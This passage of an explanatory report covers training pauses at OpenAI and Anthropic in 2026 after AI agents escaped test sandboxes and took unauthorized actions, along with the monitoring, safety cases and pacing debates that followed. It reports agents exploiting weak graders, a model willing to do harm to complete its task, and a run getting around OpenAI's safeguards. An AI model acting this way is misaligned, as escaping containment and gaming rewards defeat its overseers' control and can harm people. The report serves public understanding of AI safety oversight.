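Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold. Each could resume once engineers had moved it to an environment that met the new rules, and OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work. This order matters because stopping safety research during a pause wastes some of the time gained.

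OpenAI set a much vaguer condition for its largest planned RL run. It first wanted to use smaller runs and tests to learn how the model behaved, confirm that the safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment. It did not say how much evidence would be enough. By early December there was no public report that the run had started. OpenAI could have started it unannounced or replaced it with a different plan, and outsiders would have trouble telling because the company has not identified the run by name.

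### Anthropic's higher-risk environments

In mid-August Anthropic published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. About two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it, too, had paused some training.

After its models took unauthorized actions in security tests, Anthropic suspended higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks. An RL environment consists of tasks, the tools the model can use, and a scoring method. A company can suspend some environments and keep training a model on the rest. Anthropic also stopped outside groups from running hacking tests on unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that most RL had resumed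 by the time of the disclosure. Some high-risk environments remained suspended, pending human review or better monitoring tools.

If the several weeks began in late July, the suspension was still in force or had just ended when Anthropic said it had no need to pause. The two statements can both be true, because the earlier one was about the dangers of more capable models, while the suspension was about weak test environments. But readers of the August report could easily have concluded that all of Anthropic's training was continuing as usual.

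During the pause, Anthropic hardened its sandboxes and installed real-time monitoring of its models. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

Starting in April, it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and their old teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return. This helps protect safety work from commercial pressure, because managers who want their engineers back have a reason to help them finish the work.

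### OpenAI's second pause

The run of 20 September got around OpenAI's August improvements about a month after the company made them. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it was again pausing training of its most capable models. It had also stopped them from producing any output. According to Kahn, OpenAI would restart training only after it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and carried out more red-teaming, in which people or models try to break the safeguards.

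凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese report on a later OpenAI statement, says the pause lasted 11 days and that training and testing resumed on 1 October. The 11 days seem to start on the day of the incident. This pause was shorter than the summer one but covered more, since it was not limited to RL on models meant for release.

OpenAI could end this pause quickly partly because it had a specific fault to repair. Engineers can retry the same route out of a sandbox to see whether it is closed. Red-teaming is a broader test, but a gap may remain even if it finds nothing. The August changes had also included testing against attacks, but that testing missed the gap the model found in September. No similar test can show that a model is aligned, which helps explain why the held run had no date.

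Three days before the October restart, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear regulators use safety cases. OpenAI called them an aspiration for AI and was still working on a framework, so they could not yet have been a settled requirement for the restart.

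By 18 November, 凤凰网 reports, OpenAI had added safety cases to its process. If a model did not meet the required standard, the company would pause its training or delay its release. OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back because the model needed more time to meet the standard. The company also acknowledged that several layers of isolation could not guarantee that a more capable model would stay contained.

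### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision.

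Anthropic had not begun the run, so it had no checkpoint to save and no half-trained model to examine. A run is easiest to delay at this point, and the company can still change the data and methods from the first step. If it had found the same problems midway through pretraining, it would have had to choose between continuing with a flawed model and discarding weeks of computing.

The delay did not affect the Claude models already available to customers. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference to safety and security work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company would postpone the run again if necessary. January is therefore the earliest date for the run, and Anthropic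 still has to judge whether its security and alignment are good enough.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. The wording allows safety researchers to use the model at once. It also lets Anthropic decide which models "advance the frontier", and a company that releases many small improvements could interpret the phrase narrowly.

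Some readers doubted that the pretraining delay was a real sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would spend the next six weeks on its later training. Developers do alternate between these stages, so a gap between pretraining runs is not by itself evidence of restraint. Another commenter replied that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee would probably expose it. The transfer of more than 100 people also counts against the suspicion, since an ordinary gap would not require it.

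### What happened to the affected models

A more secure sandbox limits what a model can do but does not remove what it has already learned. Nolan reports that both companies identified their RL environments as a source of the unwanted behaviour. Redwood Research, which examined the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI, described the agents as seeking high scores rather than pursuing a long-term scheme. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet, and that it was willing to do harm to complete its task.

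If reinforcement learning had rewarded this behaviour, resuming from the same weights would leave the tendency in place. OpenAI's August statement describes changes to future training: scoring methods that better detect unsafe actions, more training in honesty, and less reward for exploiting weak graders or tools. Such training might teach a model to avoid only the behaviour its graders can detect.

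OpenAI did not say in that statement whether it had rolled the models involved in the July attack back to earlier checkpoints, retrained them or left them unchanged. Press accounts of Anthropic's pause do not include this information for its models either. OpenAI did announce that it would not resume training the model from 20 September. For the other runs, "resumed" may mean that training continued from the last checkpoint before the pause.

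### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said the new security work had caused great cost and delay, but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the engineers' time and the delay to new models, which may well have cost more.

The monitoring that OpenAI added could eventually cost more time than the pause did. If its 20% overhead has to come from the same chips, a run that would have taken 10 weeks takes 12, so each such run loses as much time as the whole summer pause. (This assumes that the model's attempts, which are the part OpenAI monitors, take up all the computing in the run.)

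The main harm to Anthropic from the November delay is probably lost time against its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise gives no sign that a delay of this size hurts a company's share price.

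### Why six weeks may delay danger by only three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how long Anthropic's measures would delay dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate for the pretraining delay was only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

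The figure is so low because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. A calculation much cruder than the group's model illustrates this. If the postponed model would make research 6% faster than the current one does, then the company loses 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of research, by going without it for 42 days. The researchers may also find better training methods in the meantime, so the January run could produce a better model than the November run would have.

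The 14-day wait could have a larger effect, because Anthropic would apply it repeatedly, including to later models that may speed up research far more. If a model doubled the pace of research, waiting 14 days to use it would lose the equivalent of 14 days of work at the old pace. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model separately to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. The table combines their results with Lifland's and includes the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

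| Wait before using each new model for capabilities research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

These estimates are medians or central results from one model of how AI progress might accelerate, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that Anthropic keeps the wait in place throughout the period of accelerating progress, although so far the company has promised only an experiment.

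In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would gain far less time than that. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström compares the promise to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 kilometres an hour instead of 90, when the only safe choice is to stop.

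The estimate of 2 to 3 days is a strong reason to reject any claim that the delay slows AI progress much. It is a weaker objection to Anthropic's stated reason, making this particular model safer. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of the weights even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date. Whether the delay was worthwhile for safety depends on what Anthropic achieves before January.

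### Who decides when to restart

Supporters see the pauses as evidence that companies will slow down when they have to. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that the length of a delay matters less than whether a company takes enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. He also warned that the strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally.

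Both of Freedman's concerns apply to the decision to restart. The company that lost control of its agents decides whether it has fixed the problem, and it loses money with every extra week of delay. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* expressed doubt that OpenAI's pause would last under commercial pressure, after its agents had escaped from test environments at least three times in three weeks. The September incident provided stronger evidence for that doubt. It shows that OpenAI's judgement in August was wrong, but it doesn't prove that the company restarted because of commercial pressure, since OpenAI may have believed its repairs were sufficient.

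Companies that commit in advance to pausing can later rewrite those commitments. Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it weakened that wording in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, days after the framework had slowed work on Astra. It had a reasonable case for the rewrite, because most of the document dated from 2023 and dealt with dangers that were theoretical at the time. The new version could be stricter, but OpenAI would still be writing the rules it has to follow.

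Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the temporary slowdowns a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than separate decisions by each company. Outsiders may not learn of a pause until it is nearly over, as happened with Anthropic's higher-risk environments, so they have no chance to question the conditions for restarting beforehand.

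OpenAI and Anthropic responded in part by arranging for METR, an independent evaluation group, to review their incidents. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. By November, Anthropic had begun working with them. Outside review makes a false claim about a pause harder to sustain, but the role Amodei described does not include the power to stop a run or prevent a restart.

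Both companies also say they can't solve the problem alone. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Jakub Pachocki called for tools to coordinate the pace of development between companies and countries. Anthropic said it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for this as soon as possible.

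Until such a mechanism exists, a company has an argument for continuing even if it thinks the race is dangerous. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated it with rough odds. If a company believes that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it leads but only 60% if a rival does, stopping alone makes a good result less likely. This argument is weak because every company can make it, each with a flattering estimate of itself. It also leaves out the possibility that one company's pause could help persuade others to stop.

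*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if the talks fail. They disagree largely because they have different estimates of how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference, while Lifland expects alignment to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the safety standard that Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate".

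Amodei is closer to his critics on who should decide. He proposes letting the government block internal training, as well as releases, when the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland agrees, and argues that giving officials this power has many problems but is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. Amodei's proposal is still an early outline for a law, so Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether to begin the run.
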